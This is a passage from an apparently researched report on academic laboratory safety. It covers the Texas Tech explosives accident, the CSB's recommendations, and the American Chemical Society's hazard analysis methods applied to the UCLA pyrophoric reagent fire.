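The same research groups had had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, and the banging got worse. The first student fled in fright. According to the CSB's public briefing slides, the fire department responded and the building's occupants had to leave.

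The group concluded that a student should stay nearby, because emergency crews may need information. The CSB agreed that this was important but thought the group had missed more basic lessons. Nobody had planned for the worst outcome before starting the reaction, and students had no rule for when to consult a PI instead of one another.

In the other incident, a student mixed up units and made 30 g of a known energetic material, about three times as much as Brown and his colleague later made. A PI discovered the mistake at a group meeting after asking how much the student had made, and immediately divided the material into smaller, less hazardous portions. No one outside the research groups received a report.

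Dividing the 30 g dealt with the immediate danger but did not stop students from making that much again. The PIs now knew that a student could far exceed a safe quantity without anyone noticing until the work was done. The CSB thought that written procedures on the dangers of scale-up, reinforced with each new student, might have made the 2010 explosion less likely. Requiring students to tell a PI the planned quantity beforehand would have been a more direct remedy.

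Brown was present when the PI learned about the 30 g of explosive and treated such a large quantity as an urgent problem, which makes Brown's later decision harder to excuse. He had also seen that the 30 g did not explode. Other students in the groups told the CSB that they had not heard of either incident until after January 2010.

### Inspectors and professors

The chemistry department's safety adviser and an inspector from Texas Tech's EHS office both checked the department's 118 laboratories and frequently found violations. They reported the violations to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody corrected them.

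The EHS office could not close a laboratory, and it was also poorly placed to get help from the officials with authority over professors and research. It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. The provost had authority over professors, and the vice president for research controlled research policy and internal research funding. EHS was neither required nor expected to send its inspection findings to either of them.

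Some PIs thought that inspectors who notified the chair of violations were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. Dominick Casadonte, who chaired the chemistry department at the time of the explosion, said in a talk ten months later, *Chemical Safety at Texas Tech* (2010), that inspections had been consistent until about 2003. After that, objections from professors, staff and graduate students had made them sporadic. The department also had a chemical safety committee, but Casadonte admitted in *Changing A Culture* (2016) that it had never met. Most of its members were professors without tenure, who could count membership towards the administrative work the university expected of them.

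Additional routine inspections would probably not have revealed the scale-up, because inspectors could not have seen any sign of it in the laboratory before the students decided to make 10 g. They could have noticed that the laboratory had no blast shields and that people were working without goggles. Students decided for themselves when to protect their eyes, several relied on ordinary prescription glasses, and the PIs made similar choices.

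### What the funder required

The funding agreements required committees to review and approve plans for research on human subjects, the care and treatment of laboratory animals, and work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, before the research could begin. They required no such approval for making explosives. Homeland Security's agreement with Northeastern contained only a general condition that made the university responsible for researchers' safety.

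The difference was largely due to legal requirements. The provisions on human and animal subjects were stock Homeland Security language that cited federal requirements. Northeastern's agreement with Texas Tech was meant to give researchers as much scientific freedom as the programme's aims allowed. Matthew Clark, who directed Homeland Security's university programmes, told Kemsley that the agency had always required researchers to follow university rules and applicable federal regulations but had never asked them to prove that they did.

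The CSB called this a missed opportunity, because a funder can end the grant. At the time, 19 federal agencies gave universities more than $25.3 billion a year for research, and not all of them put safety conditions in their grant agreements.

### How far Brown was to blame

The CSB spent little of its report on Brown's mistakes because, it argued, correcting the immediate cause of an accident prevents only the same accident from recurring. A rule about keeping goggles on while stirring, for instance, would not help a student whose flask bursts in the next room. Correcting a weakness in supervision or planning can prevent many different accidents. This reasoning does not settle how much blame an individual deserves. Federal law bars anyone from using the CSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

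Others put more responsibility on Brown. Chemjobber wrote that he bore the "lion's share" and that the group should have removed him. Taylor Eighmy, Texas Tech's vice president for research, told Kemsley that the student had "culpability here of carelessness in the lab", but he also criticised the university's safety culture. Texas Tech University's *TTU Action Plan in Response to U.S. Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* describes the accident mainly in terms of Brown's actions: he handled more material than was prudent, outside a fume hood and without a blast shield or protective wear.

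The records that Kemsley obtained support part of this criticism. They cover the earlier scale-ups and include complaints from colleagues about unlabelled items and a disorganised workspace. Brown carried as much as several grams of energetic compounds between buildings in glass vials, in a backpack or coat pocket, after someone had told him a metal container would be better. A student had told Weeks that Brown often skipped steps in characterising compounds to save time. After the explosion, officers removed several vials from Brown's home, one with a label that probably stood for the explosive triacetone triperoxide. Brown said he had absent-mindedly left vials in his pockets. None of this appears in the CSB's case study.

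At least one colleague had warned Brown of the danger and he had carried on, but the omission makes him look like a student who did not know about it. Better information alone might not have stopped him, and a hazard analysis that he completed himself and nobody else read might not have either.

But the same records strengthen the case against Brown's supervisors. None of the researchers the university interviewed reported receiving general safety training or instruction on energetic materials. Hope-Weeks never checked the quantities, and the records show no closer supervision after the complaint reached Weeks. Texas Tech's criticism of Brown for working without a blast shield is especially weak, since Eighmy acknowledged that the laboratory had none.

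Experienced explosives laboratories combine rules with personal responsibility. Chemjobber lists the practices of several, including Thomas Klapötke's group in Germany. They keep quantities small, have colleagues review planned procedures, give researchers access to more dangerous compounds only as they gain experience, and dismiss students who will not comply. Similarly, James Kaufman, the head of the Laboratory Safety Institute, told Ashley Johnson in *'One major incident away'* that working safely must be a condition of employment and that universities should discipline even prestigious PIs. However, dismissal can protect people only if supervisors know what their students are doing.

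### The four recommendations

The CSB looked beyond Texas Tech because it had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. These included a hydrogen explosion that injured four people at the University of Missouri and a fire that caused about $1 million in damage at Southern Illinois University, both in June 2010. About half of the 120 took place at public universities in states where federal OSHA rules did not protect public employees. *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (Johnson and Kemsley, 2011) gives the CSB's figure as more than 120 accidents, with one death.

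The count shows that the Texas Tech explosion was not an isolated case. It cannot be used to estimate how dangerous university laboratories were, because the United States had no national system for reporting such incidents and the CSB could not know how many it had missed.

In its report of October 2011, the CSB made four recommendations. It has since closed all of them.

| Recipient | Recommendation | CSB's decision |
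|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Tell research laboratories that they must control physical hazards as well as health hazards, at least through a safety bulletin | Acceptable action, 30 September 2013 |
| American Chemical Society | Write guidance on methods of assessing and controlling hazards in research laboratories | Exceeds recommended action, 12 August 2015 |
| Texas Tech | Extend the chemical hygiene plan to physical hazards, and verify that people at all levels follow it | Acceptable action, 1 June 2015 |
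| Texas Tech | Create a system for reporting incidents and near misses, with one authority responsible for seeing that remedies are carried out | Acceptable action, 1 June 2015 |

According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, OSHA revised the Laboratory Standard's appendix instead of issuing the bulletin because it expected the revision to have a "much greater impact". The new text included seven lessons from the Texas Tech report, including that laboratories should evaluate the hazards of particular research and control them through written protocols and training. OSHA's choice was sensible because universities often consult the standard when they write their plans. But the appendix is not mandatory, so the revision gave employers no new legal duty to evaluate physical hazards.

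The American Chemical Society responded with the 2015 guide to five hazard analysis methods. The CSB judged that the Society had done more than the board asked, partly because the Society had also published a document on safety culture.

Texas Tech released a revised chemical hygiene plan in January 2013 that included a section on physical hazards and potentially energetic materials. The CSB accepted the plan together with compulsory training and an assessment for people working in laboratories. The CSB had also asked for a programme to verify that people followed the rules, but it did not describe in its published reasons how the university checked this.

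The reporting system began in 2014 under the name SCAN, for Safety Concerns and Near-Misses. Staff and students can use an online form to report an unsafe condition or practice, anonymously if they prefer. Reports of accidents go directly to EHS and the university's risk management office, which handle them separately. The CSB noted that the university published lessons from incidents on a website and made a new assistant vice president responsible for remedies. A student in Brown's group who worried about his 5 g batches could have reported them through such a system without confronting him again.

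### New limits and new powers

After the explosion, all the universities in the ALERT programme voluntarily stopped work on energetic materials. They agreed not to resume until they had made safety changes and an independent board of explosives experts had audited their written procedures. This took about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at the other universities. But Casadonte dates the reopening of the Texas Tech laboratory to 11 February 2010, five weeks after the accident. The researchers may have returned to the room then and resumed energetic work later, since ALERT representatives visited in late May.

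The expert board recommended a limit of 500 mg for the whole programme, based on US Navy guidance that an explosion of that size can injure someone, but not permanently. Weeks and Hope-Weeks considered even this risk too high and set their own limit at 50 mg. The explosives experts Kemsley consulted had worked under limits in the same range, as the table shows.

| Quantity | Where it applied |
|---|---|
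| 10 mg | Wight's group at Utah, for sensitive explosives |
| 50 mg | The Texas Tech groups after the accident |
| 100 mg | The spoken limit at Texas Tech before the accident |
| 200–300 mg | What Texas Tech students believed they could make |
| 500 mg | A dedicated facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory; the ALERT programme after the accident |
| About 10 g | The batch of January 2010 |
| 30 g | The earlier batch with the unit error |

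The group's new limit was half the old one, but the larger change was that other people would now see the plans. Texas Tech University's *Modified Safety procedures as of 1-18-10 for the Hope-Weeks/ Weeks Labs* (2010) required a PI and the researcher to sign every protocol before work began and to send it to EHS for review. A major deviation required a new protocol. If anyone in the group considered a procedure highly hazardous, the researcher had to write a safety evaluation in the notebook beforehand, and a second person who knew the procedure had to be in the laboratory during the work. Hope-Weeks would check notebooks at weekly meetings.

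These rules would have given someone several chances to question a 10 g batch. They still left some judgement to the researcher, because they did not define a "major" deviation or a "highly hazardous" procedure. Applying the 50 mg limit to a 10 g batch would have required little judgement. The university also extended its biosafety and hazardous materials committee's work to cover research with explosives.

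EHS moved out of the facilities office, and its director began reporting to the vice president for research, whom professors could not easily ignore because that official controlled research policy and internal funds. The university could now close laboratories that seriously broke the rules, or change their locks. By 2020 the university also required professors, staff and graduate students to take a regular safety examination. Casadonte told a discussion group of the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety (DCHAS, 2020) that people who did not complete the examination did not get paid, and that everyone complied after some early trouble.

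From 2011, Homeland Security required a research safety plan in its agreements with all the university centres it funded, and the centres had to impose the same conditions on their subcontractors. Researchers had to identify the hazards of their work, professors had to oversee students, and independent experts had to review the safety protocols. ALERT's expert board would also visit each laboratory annually and could stop work at any that failed to correct its faults.

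Accidents continued at Texas Tech while it was making these changes. Texas Tech University's *Communications Regarding Jan. 7, 2010 Accident* lists two more in October 2011, one in the chemistry department five days before the CSB published its findings. In March 2016, a vial exploded during an experiment that followed a published procedure. According to Casadonte, the student was working in a fume hood, wearing goggles, gloves and a lab coat, and had only minor cuts to the hands. EHS and the PI could identify the chemicals immediately from the student's electronic notebook.

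Casadonte said in 2020 that the department felt different, but that it had not formally tracked what graduate students thought of the changes. He and his colleagues had left Brown out of their two retrospective articles on the accident because they worried about traumatising him again.

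## The American Chemical Society's guide to hazard analysis

Dominick Casadonte, who chaired Texas Tech's chemistry department at the time of the explosion, later helped write the guide that the CSB had requested from the American Chemical Society. He served on a task force of 12 people, eight of them from universities, which the Society's Committee on Chemical Safety set up in coordination with the Division of Chemical Health and Safety. Kimberly Jeskie, a hazard analysis expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Another 16 people worked on the individual methods, and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, gave money.

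The Society released the first version of the guide on 10 September 2013. In its press release, *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013), Jeskie said that people who design experiments often fail to identify all the hazards, "especially physical hazards". The Laboratory Standard had left physical hazards largely to employee training.

The committee then revised the text in response to readers' comments. Kemsley (2015) announced the new version in *Updated hazard evaluation guidelines released* on 26 May 2015, and three days later the American Chemical Society told its members that it had posted the final report. Both versions contain the same five methods. In 2016 the Society turned the guide into a website. According to The Synergist's *New Web Resource Focuses on Hazard Assessment in Research Laboratories*, the site added advice on assembling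 an analysis team and provided templates for each method.

A larger revision began in April 2023. *ACS Committee on Chemical Safety, Safety Advisory Panel 2023 Meeting Report* (Gordon, 2023) describes a two-year project with 22 members, six of whom had served on the original task force. Their draft table of contents centres on RAMP (recognise hazards, assess risks, minimise risks and prepare for emergencies). Of the five methods, only what-if analysis has its own chapter. Standard operating procedures appear under minimising risk, and the other three methods are not named, although an entry on "tools/techniques" could include them. In October 2025, six months after the project was due to end, a DCHAS resource list (2025) still directed readers to the collection of methods drawn from the original guide.

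### Seven requirements and five methods

The task force started from the view that a good method allows a thorough analysis of the hazards and leads to controls that make the work safe. Its members then agreed on seven further qualities that a method needed before researchers would accept it. A method should:

- leave researchers free to do exploratory science;
- help a PI keep the group safe;
- fit the research environment and have a connection to the research itself;
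- be intuitive, easy to use and adaptable to a rapid pace;
- be easy for an institution to modify and make its own;
- produce a document that can join the research record, that researchers find useful and that they can share;
- cover many kinds of hazard.

Most of these qualities concern whether people would use the method rather than how many hazards it would find. That was a reasonable priority after Texas Tech, where the PIs had not read all of their university's chemical hygiene plan. But the qualities can conflict, since a method that suits a rapid pace may not be thorough.

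The table shows the five methods the task force chose. The last column gives the methods' ratings for research and development in the industrial chart that the CSB reprinted from *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*.

| Method | What people do | Industrial chart, research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Control banding | Sort work into a few hazard levels, each with a fixed set of controls | Not listed |
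| Job hazard analysis | Split a task into steps and list the hazards and controls of each | Not listed |
| What-if analysis | Ask what could go wrong and what would follow | Recommended |
| Checklists | Answer set questions or confirm set steps | Not recommended |
| Structured development of SOPs | Examine every aspect of an experiment, then write the procedure | Not listed |

The task force and the chart therefore agree on only one method. The chart also recommends preliminary hazard analysis, an early, broad look at the main dangers, and relative ranking, which compares processes to find the most hazardous. Control banding somewhat resembles relative ranking, because both sort work by its danger before anyone studies the details. What-if analysis is the only method the chart recommends for all seven activities it covers, from research to decommissioning a plant, so its prominence in the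 2023 draft is unsurprising.

The choice of checklists is the clearest departure from the chart. Industry uses them in pilot plants and routine operation, where engineers already know which steps matter, but researchers lack that experience with a new experiment. The task force chose checklists partly because researchers and safety staff already used them more than any other method and would need little time to learn a new checklist. University laboratories also do much routine work, such as storing waste and changing gas cylinders, to which the chart's advice on research applies less well. The guide also includes HazOp, in its chapter on what-if analysis, although the chart advises against it for research.

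The CSB wrote that industrial standards "are not fully transferable" to academic laboratories, but the guide's foreword omits "fully" when it quotes this passage, which makes the gap between industry and universities look wider. The omission matters because the task force borrowed heavily from industry and adapted existing methods, which makes sense if those methods are partly transferable. The guide's chapter on control banding describes an idea from industrial hygiene, its appendix on job hazard analysis draws on an OSHA publication, and its glossary takes its definition of what-if analysis from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

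### The common procedure

All five methods fit into the same procedure, which the American Chemical Society presents as a counterpart to the scientific method.

The researcher first defines the scope, the task or group of tasks to analyse. The Society considers this step important and often missed. An institution can treat all the work in one laboratory as a single scope and add separate analyses for more dangerous activities, such as work with pyrophoric chemicals. Alternatively, it can ask each person to analyse their own tasks, or it can analyse each protocol separately. The Society accepts any of these approaches, but they will reveal different things. For example, an analysis of a whole laboratory may record that the group uses tert-butyllithium without anyone considering the length of the needle used to transfer it.

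The next step is to identify the hazards. Agents and conditions are usually easier to recognise than activities. For example, a bottle of flammable solvent has a warning label, but there is no label for the dangers of repeating last month's reaction on a larger scale. The researcher then evaluates the risk of each hazard and selects controls in the order of the hierarchy.

Before the work begins, someone has to confirm that the controls are in place and working, and that the people doing the work have enough training to do it alone. If they meet something unexpected, they should pause and check whether the analysis still applies. Afterwards they ask whether an unforeseen hazard appeared, whether each control performed as expected and whether there were any near misses. They add the answers to the analysis for the next run. At Texas Tech, this review might have changed the group's procedures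 after the 30 g batch.

The Society recommends analyzing hazards with students, colleagues and support staff who have different experience, and walking through the space where the work will happen, rather than working alone or entirely on paper. This is because of "unconscious incompetence", in which people do not know that they lack the knowledge a task requires, and so cannot correct the problem by thinking harder. A group new to hazard analysis should assume that it has this problem and start small, perhaps with extra protection.

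The guide also assigns responsibilities. Administrators decide how much risk the institution will tolerate and make sure researchers have the training and tools for an analysis. The PI analyses proposed work, involves the people who will perform it, and makes following the agreed controls a condition of staying on the project. A PI may delegate daily safety duties to a laboratory manager but remains accountable for them. Researchers report changes and challenge colleagues who ignore the controls. Safety staff take part "as needed", so they may never see an experiment that nobody recognises as dangerous.

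### When the work changes

A hazard analysis covers the work as planned. Change control means checking whether the existing analysis is still sufficient for new plans. The CSB had found no guidelines for change control in research laboratories, and the Society devoted a chapter to it. The chapter attributes many accidents to unrecognised changes and lists examples to watch for, which the table groups by subject.

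| Subject | Changes to watch for |
|---|---|
| Materials | A reactant with an extra functional group (a set of atoms that affects how a molecule reacts); a different solvent; older or newer material, another concentration or a trace contaminant; products with unknown hazards; new waste or more frequent cleaning |
| Quantity | Scale-up |
| Equipment and methods | New equipment, technology or techniques; modified equipment, or equipment used in a different way; experimental settings that no longer work |
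| People | A newcomer; the loss of someone experienced; stress or fatigue |
| Surroundings | A new location; different humidity or less control of temperature; something unexpectedly available or missing |

One change often causes another. Scaling up led to extra syringe fills at UCLA and to lumps that needed breaking up with a pestle at Texas Tech. A researcher who considered only the larger quantity could miss these handling problems, so it makes sense to go through the list again after each change of plan.

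The Society gives several reasons why people overlook changes. Some changes are subtle. A person who does not understand why a control exists is unlikely to notice when a change makes it inadequate. People also perceive risk differently, and a mistaken belief that a control is sufficient grows stronger if they keep relying on the control and nobody challenges them. This last reason fits the reports that Brown had been making gram-scale batches for months.

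Because individual judgement is unreliable in these ways, most of the Society's remedies involve other people or set a fixed time for review. The Society recommends that laboratories review their hazard evaluations periodically and make them easy to revise. It also recommends that researchers from outside the project observe the work and ask questions, and that groups discuss near misses. Researchers should record hazards in their notebooks, papers and presentations so that others learn about them.

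Thresholds need the least judgement. A laboratory decides in advance that work beyond a certain point requires authorisation. Some thresholds come from regulations, such as those on X-ray equipment, biological work and controlled substances. A laboratory or institution has to use its own expertise to set others, and the Society's examples are scaling up energetic materials, aligning lasers and working with engineered nanomaterials. The chapter suggests no figures for these. The limits that explosives experts gave Kemsley ranged from 10 to 500 mg, so a single national figure for energetic materials would have been hard to justify.

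The guide also does not specify who may authorise work above a threshold. It tells departments to establish who can approve a project, experiment or task and when it needs approval again, and tells researchers to know who has this authority. Institutions can therefore adapt the method, as the task force intended, but a department can also leave the decision to the PI alone.

The two accidents suggest that the choice of approver matters. Weeks saw no reason to make 10 g, so he would presumably have refused if the Texas Tech students had needed his permission. Harran thought Sangji's quantity was reasonable when he learned of it. If she had needed his approval above a certain quantity, they might have had a useful conversation about syringes and cannulas, but he could also have approved the quantity and left the method of transfer to her. A second reviewer who had handled similar volumes would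 have been more likely to ask about the equipment. For the most dangerous work, a department would do better to also require approval from someone outside the research group.

### Checklists

A checklist makes up for lapses in memory and attention. The guide's main example is one that Peter Pronovost, a doctor, wrote to prevent infections when hospital staff insert lines into patients in intensive care. It listed five critical steps, and the hospital's management gave nurses the authority to stop the procedure if anyone missed one. The American Chemical Society considers this support essential, because junior people hesitate to stop work that their superiors are doing. A graduate student whose PI skips a precaution is in much the same position as those nurses.

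Pronovost's list is what the Society calls a process-based checklist, which works for a task with known steps. For a new or loosely defined task, the Society recommends a behaviour-based checklist, with broader questions such as whether the work will involve toxic, pyrophoric or explosive materials. A "yes" leads to further precautions. A laboratory can use the broad questions to find its most dangerous activities and then write a process-based checklist for each.

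The weakness of both is that people tend to consider only what is on the list. UCLA's annual inspection had this problem, since an inspector could complete the checklist without learning about the next experiment. A yes-or-no answer may also not show how serious a hazard is, so some of the guide's sample checklists ask users to rate likelihood and severity instead. Ratings distinguish the risks better but require more training, because different people may rate the same hazard differently.

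### Structured development of SOPs

The most demanding method produces a standard operating procedure from a detailed study of the experiment. The researcher fills in a table with rows for 12 subjects, including materials, equipment, human factors, waste and emergency resources. For each subject, the researcher lists the hazards, considers the most likely and most severe failures, consults the literature and experienced people, and chooses controls. The researcher then asks what could still go wrong and prepares a second plan in case the first fails.

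In the guide's example, a fairly new graduate student wants to use carbon monoxide in a fume hood. The gas is toxic, extremely flammable and supplied in a pressurised cylinder. The student has limited English and has not done this experiment before. A safety data sheet would cover the gas, but the table also has a row for human factors, which lists the risks that the student may misunderstand the instructions and be unable to summon help.

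Based on these observations, the laboratory should order the smallest suitable cylinder, preferably of a non-flammable mixture, and fit a valve at the point of use so that someone can shut off the gas quickly. The student should test the connections for leaks, remove sources of ignition, practise with a harmless substance or on a smaller scale, and not work alone if the experiment requires someone on hand to help in an emergency. After the analysis, the student writes the procedure, including the warning signs of trouble, and asks the supervisor and other laboratory workers to review it.

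This method's strength is that it examines combinations of hazards. A leak and a language barrier are each manageable, but together they could delay the response to a poisoning. Its drawback is the time it takes. The Society recommends practising simpler methods first and says that this one does not suit anyone who wants a "quick-and-dirty" answer, so it fits poorly with the task force's own wish for methods that are easy to use at a rapid pace. The Society suggests shortening it for simple, well-tested or unchanging experiments, which would leave the full version for work such as the carbon monoxide experiment.

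### Risk rating and its problems

Several of the methods allow users to give each risk a number. Appendix B of the guide explains the calculation:

Risk rating = severity of consequences × probability of occurrence

On the guide's first scale, severity runs from 1 (no injuries) to 4 (life-threatening injuries from a single exposure). Probability runs from 1 ("rare", or 1 to 10 per cent) to 4 (90 to 100 per cent). A value of 0 means the material or operation is not present. The product of severity and probability falls into one of four risk levels. A low risk is acceptable, a medium risk calls for corrective action, a high risk is tolerable only with strict controls and oversight, and a critical risk is intolerable and should involve senior management.

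On this scale, an event that is certain to happen but injures nobody scores 1 × 4 = 4. A rare event that could kill someone scores 4 × 1 = 4, so both count as low risk. The American Chemical Society rejects this result because most people would not call a potentially lethal activity low-risk, however small the probability. A second scale therefore replaces the severity values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 5, 10 and 20. The table compares the two scales.

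| Event | First scale | Weighted scale |
|---|---|---|
| No injury, almost certain | 1 × 4 = 4, low | 1 × 4 = 4, low |
| Minor injury, likely (50–90 per cent) | 2 × 3 = 6, medium | 5 × 3 = 15, medium |
| Minor injury, almost certain | 2 × 4 = 8, high | 5 × 4 = 20, high |
| Life-threatening injury, rare (1–10 per cent) | 4 × 1 = 4, low | 20 × 1 = 20, high |

The new weights raise the potentially lethal event from low to high and rank it above a likely minor injury instead of below it, although neither event has changed. The numbers are labels for ranked categories, and the guide describes the first scale as arbitrary. Multiplying them does not measure expected harm, so a rating of 20 does not mean five times as much expected harm as a rating of 4. Even on the weighted scale, a near-certain minor injury and a rare lethal one have the same score.

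The probability scale also has no category between "not present" and 1 per cent, and it does not specify whether the percentage refers to one run, a year or some other period. If it refers to one run, a researcher who did an experiment every week for a year, with a 1 per cent chance of death each time, would have about a 41 per cent chance of dying. The first scale would rate each run as an acceptable risk. The weighted scale would rate it as high, but would give the same rating to an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of death, because "rare" is the lowest category for work that actually takes place. Once controls have brought the probability of death into this category, improving them cannot lower the rating.

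The result also depends on the user's estimate of probability. The Texas Tech students believed that hexane would keep their compound from exploding, so they might well have chosen "rare". The explosion would then have rated low on the first scale, even at the maximum severity. On the weighted scale it would have rated high, which calls for routine monitoring and oversight, but only if the students had recognised how badly 5 g of the compound could injure someone.

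The Society responds to such difficulties by saying that ratings are meant to separate the most serious risks from the minor ones, so that institutions know where to direct attention and money. It says each institution should choose values that reflect its own priorities, and people who assign ratings need training so that their results are comparable. This is a fair defence of using ratings to decide which experiments need closer review, but not of treating a low rating as permission to proceed. The ratings also do not help much in choosing between two controls, since large improvements may leave the number unchanged.

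The severity estimate matters more than the probability estimate for deciding who should review an experiment. Every potentially life-threatening activity is rated high or critical on the weighted scale, whatever probability the researcher chooses. A laboratory could get the same result with a simpler rule that any experiment capable of killing or maiming someone must be reviewed by a second person before it starts.

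## Job hazard analysis, applied to the UCLA transfer

A second person can review an experiment properly only if its procedure is written down. In a job hazard analysis (JHA), the researcher splits a task into steps and lists the hazards, risk and controls for each step. Nobody had done this for the tert-butyllithium transfer that killed Sheri Sangji.

Job hazard analysis, also called job safety analysis (JSA), is much older than the American Chemical Society's guide. According to *Application of and Benefits of JSA*, the American steel industry used it in the 1920s and 1930s, and the practice of breaking work into sub-tasks goes back to Frederick Taylor's *Scientific Management* of 1911. The U.S. Department of Labor says the method focuses on the relationship between the worker, the task, the tools and the work environment. The American Chemical Society describes it almost identically, but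 with "researcher" in place of "worker". This focus suits the UCLA transfer, in which the syringe and needle mattered as well as the chemical.

### Who writes the analysis, and when

The person who will do the work starts the analysis, using a template from the research group or institution and asking EHS for advice as needed. The American Chemical Society's reasons are that this person knows the details of the work and that people are more likely to use a document they helped write. The society adds that novices should always have guidance, and that even experienced researchers should ask for help rating hazards outside their field.

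Not every task needs an analysis. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) says some facilities exempt low-risk routine tasks, and warns that excessive requirements can turn the analysis into a box-checking exercise. The table compares the Society's examples of work suited to the analysis with Sangji's transfer.

| Work that may call for an analysis | Sangji's transfer |
|---|---|
| It could cause severe or disabling injury, even if it never has before | Yes. The liquid ignites in air |
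| One simple human error could cause a severe accident | Yes. Pulling a plunger too far was enough |
| It is new to the laboratory, or a routine procedure has changed | Yes, if the researcher counts three times the quantity as a change |
| It is complex enough to need written instructions | Yes. The supplier had published a bulletin on it |
| The people doing it are students new to laboratory work | Not strictly. She was an employee with some experience, but not with this kind of reagent |

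The researcher first searches the records of the laboratory and institution, the scientific literature and databases of lessons learned for past accidents, near misses and damage to equipment. At UCLA, the safety office could have told Sangji about the student who was burned in 2007 while working without a lab coat. But the most relevant near misses, those with syringe plungers, seem to have existed only in the memory of Paul Hurley, who was supposed to train her. Sangji would have learned of them only by asking him or at a group meeting, which the American Chemical Society considers a good place to discuss the hazards of current work.

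The researcher then lists the steps in order. It helps to watch someone perform the task, or to rehearse it without the dangerous reagent. The University of Illinois' *Job Hazard Analysis (JHA)* (2026), a template for engineering laboratories, states that six to eight steps are enough for most jobs and advises dividing longer jobs into separate analyses.

For each step, the researcher fills in four columns: the step itself, its hazards, the risk level and the controls. Appendix D of the American Chemical Society's guide lists types of hazard to consider, such as flammable liquids and electric shock. The list also includes "human error", defined as a design, procedure or piece of equipment that invites mistakes, and Sangji's nearly full syringe would belong in that category.

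The table is followed by a short checklist of hazards, a space for the supervisor's comments, and signature lines for the laboratory worker and for the supervisor or PI.

### Describing a hazard in five parts

The American Chemical Society asks for a scenario with five parts, because a one-word entry such as "fire" does not help anyone choose a control. The table applies the five parts to the UCLA transfer.

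| Part | UCLA transfer |
|---|---|
| Where it happens | In a fume hood, possibly with open solvent nearby |
| Who or what it happens to | The chemist's hands, torso and clothing |
| Trigger | The plunger comes out of the barrel |
| Outcome | The liquid ignites and sets fire to the clothing, causing severe burns or death |
| Contributing factors | A nearly full plastic syringe, a bottle held by hand, repeated fills, no lab coat, no experienced chemist watching |

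The trigger and the contributing factors are the most useful parts here, because having to explain how the liquid could escape makes a researcher more likely to consider the syringe. A researcher who simply writes that the liquid is pyrophoric may think only of gloves and a fire extinguisher.

### The guide's example: neutralising acetic acid

The American Chemical Society's completed example covers a less dangerous task. A researcher wants to neutralise 350 mL of waste that contains water, two salts and 200 mL of glacial (nearly pure) acetic acid. The waste is in a volumetric flask, which has a long, narrow neck and is used to measure an exact volume.

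The analysis has four steps:

1. Pour the solution into a beaker and fill it no more than one-third full. The hazards are inhalation, spills and skin contact.
2. Place the beaker in an ice bath and stir. The hazards are the same.
3. Add sodium hydroxide solution slowly until the pH is between 5 and 9. The reaction gives off heat, so the researcher watches the thermometer and pauses if the temperature approaches 90 °C.
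4. Let the mixture cool, then transfer it to a labelled waste container.

The risk level is moderate for the third step and low to moderate for the others. The controls include a fume hood, splash goggles, gloves, a lab coat and a spill kit. If the heat gets out of control, the researcher lowers the front of the hood, leaves the room and calls the supervisor.

The supervisor's first comment is "Never neutralize in a volumetric flask." The narrow neck traps heat and gas, and the flask can violently expel its contents. The researcher's first step moves the liquid to a beaker, but the table doesn't explain why this is necessary, so a student in a hurry could skip the transfer to avoid washing a beaker.

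The supervisor also points out that glacial acetic acid is flammable, which the researcher's table omits, and questions whether to neutralise the waste at all. The solution contains zinc sulphate, which harms aquatic life, so it cannot go down the drain even after neutralisation. Cancelling the job would eliminate its hazards.

Neither of them mentions how much liquid the beaker will have to hold. Neutralising 200 mL of glacial acetic acid takes about 580 mL of sodium hydroxide at the stated 6 moles per litre. A beaker that is one-third full at the start would be almost nine-tenths full of hot mixture at the end. The researcher should choose a larger beaker, but could easily miss this because the volume appears in the first step and the base in the third.

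### A reconstructed analysis for tert-butyllithium

The table below is a reconstruction made with hindsight, and nobody at UCLA wrote it. Most of the controls come from UCLA's *Procedures for Safe Use of Pyrophoric Liquid Reagents* (2009), which the chemistry department issued two months after the fire, and from UC Irvine's *Procedures for Safe Use of Pyrophoric Reagents* (2024). The advice to close containers of flammable liquids comes from the University of Toledo's sample procedure for tert-butyllithium. The risk levels are estimates of the risk before any controls, using the weighted scale in the American Chemical Society's guide.

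| Work step | Hazards | Risk level | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the volume and equipment | One syringe cannot hold 159.5 mL, so the chemist must refill it | High | Make less, or use a cannula; get the PI's approval; rehearse |
| 2. Prepare the hood and protective clothing | Solvents or paper feed a fire; damp equipment reacts with the liquid | High | Remove everything unnecessary; close flammable liquids; dry the equipment; wear a fire-resistant coat, gloves and eye protection; locate the shower |
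| 3. Set up the bottle and flask | The bottle moves, or air gets in | High | Clamp both vessels; supply inert gas |
| 4. Transfer the liquid | Liquid escapes and ignites on the chemist | High | Push it through a cannula with nitrogen; have an experienced user watch |
| 5. Clean the equipment | Residue ignites or jams a syringe; the rinsing solvent burns | High | Cap the reagent bottle; rinse equipment at once; keep solvents closed until needed |

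Every step is rated high because a fire at any of them could kill someone, so the risk column does not show which step needs the most attention.

The first step is the easiest to leave out because it happens before the chemist touches the bottle. If the table began with "fill the syringe", the plan would already include the syringe, and perhaps nobody would question it.

Listing the cleaning separately also draws attention to hexane, whose presence in Sangji's hood is disputed. UCLA tells researchers to rinse needles and syringes with hexane after a transfer, so a chemist might keep some nearby for cleaning. There is no evidence that Sangji had it there for this purpose, but an analyst could not tell from the reaction alone which solvents might be in the hood.

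### Where the published advice disagrees

The controls in the reconstruction are less settled than they look. The table compares the sources already mentioned with two others on handling these liquids: UC Santa Barbara's *LABORATORY SAFETY FACT SHEET #34* and *Operating Procedures for handling Pyrophoric Liquids from a bottle*, a University of Wisconsin procedure by Mitra and West.

| Source | When to use a cannula | Advice on syringes |
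|---|---|---|
| UCLA | From 10 mL | Fill no more than 60 per cent full, and draw at most 10 mL; pull the plunger gently |
| University of Toledo | Above 10 mL, by implication | Suitable for 10 mL or less |
| UC Santa Barbara | Above 20 mL, or use a 20 mL syringe repeatedly | Smaller syringes are better |
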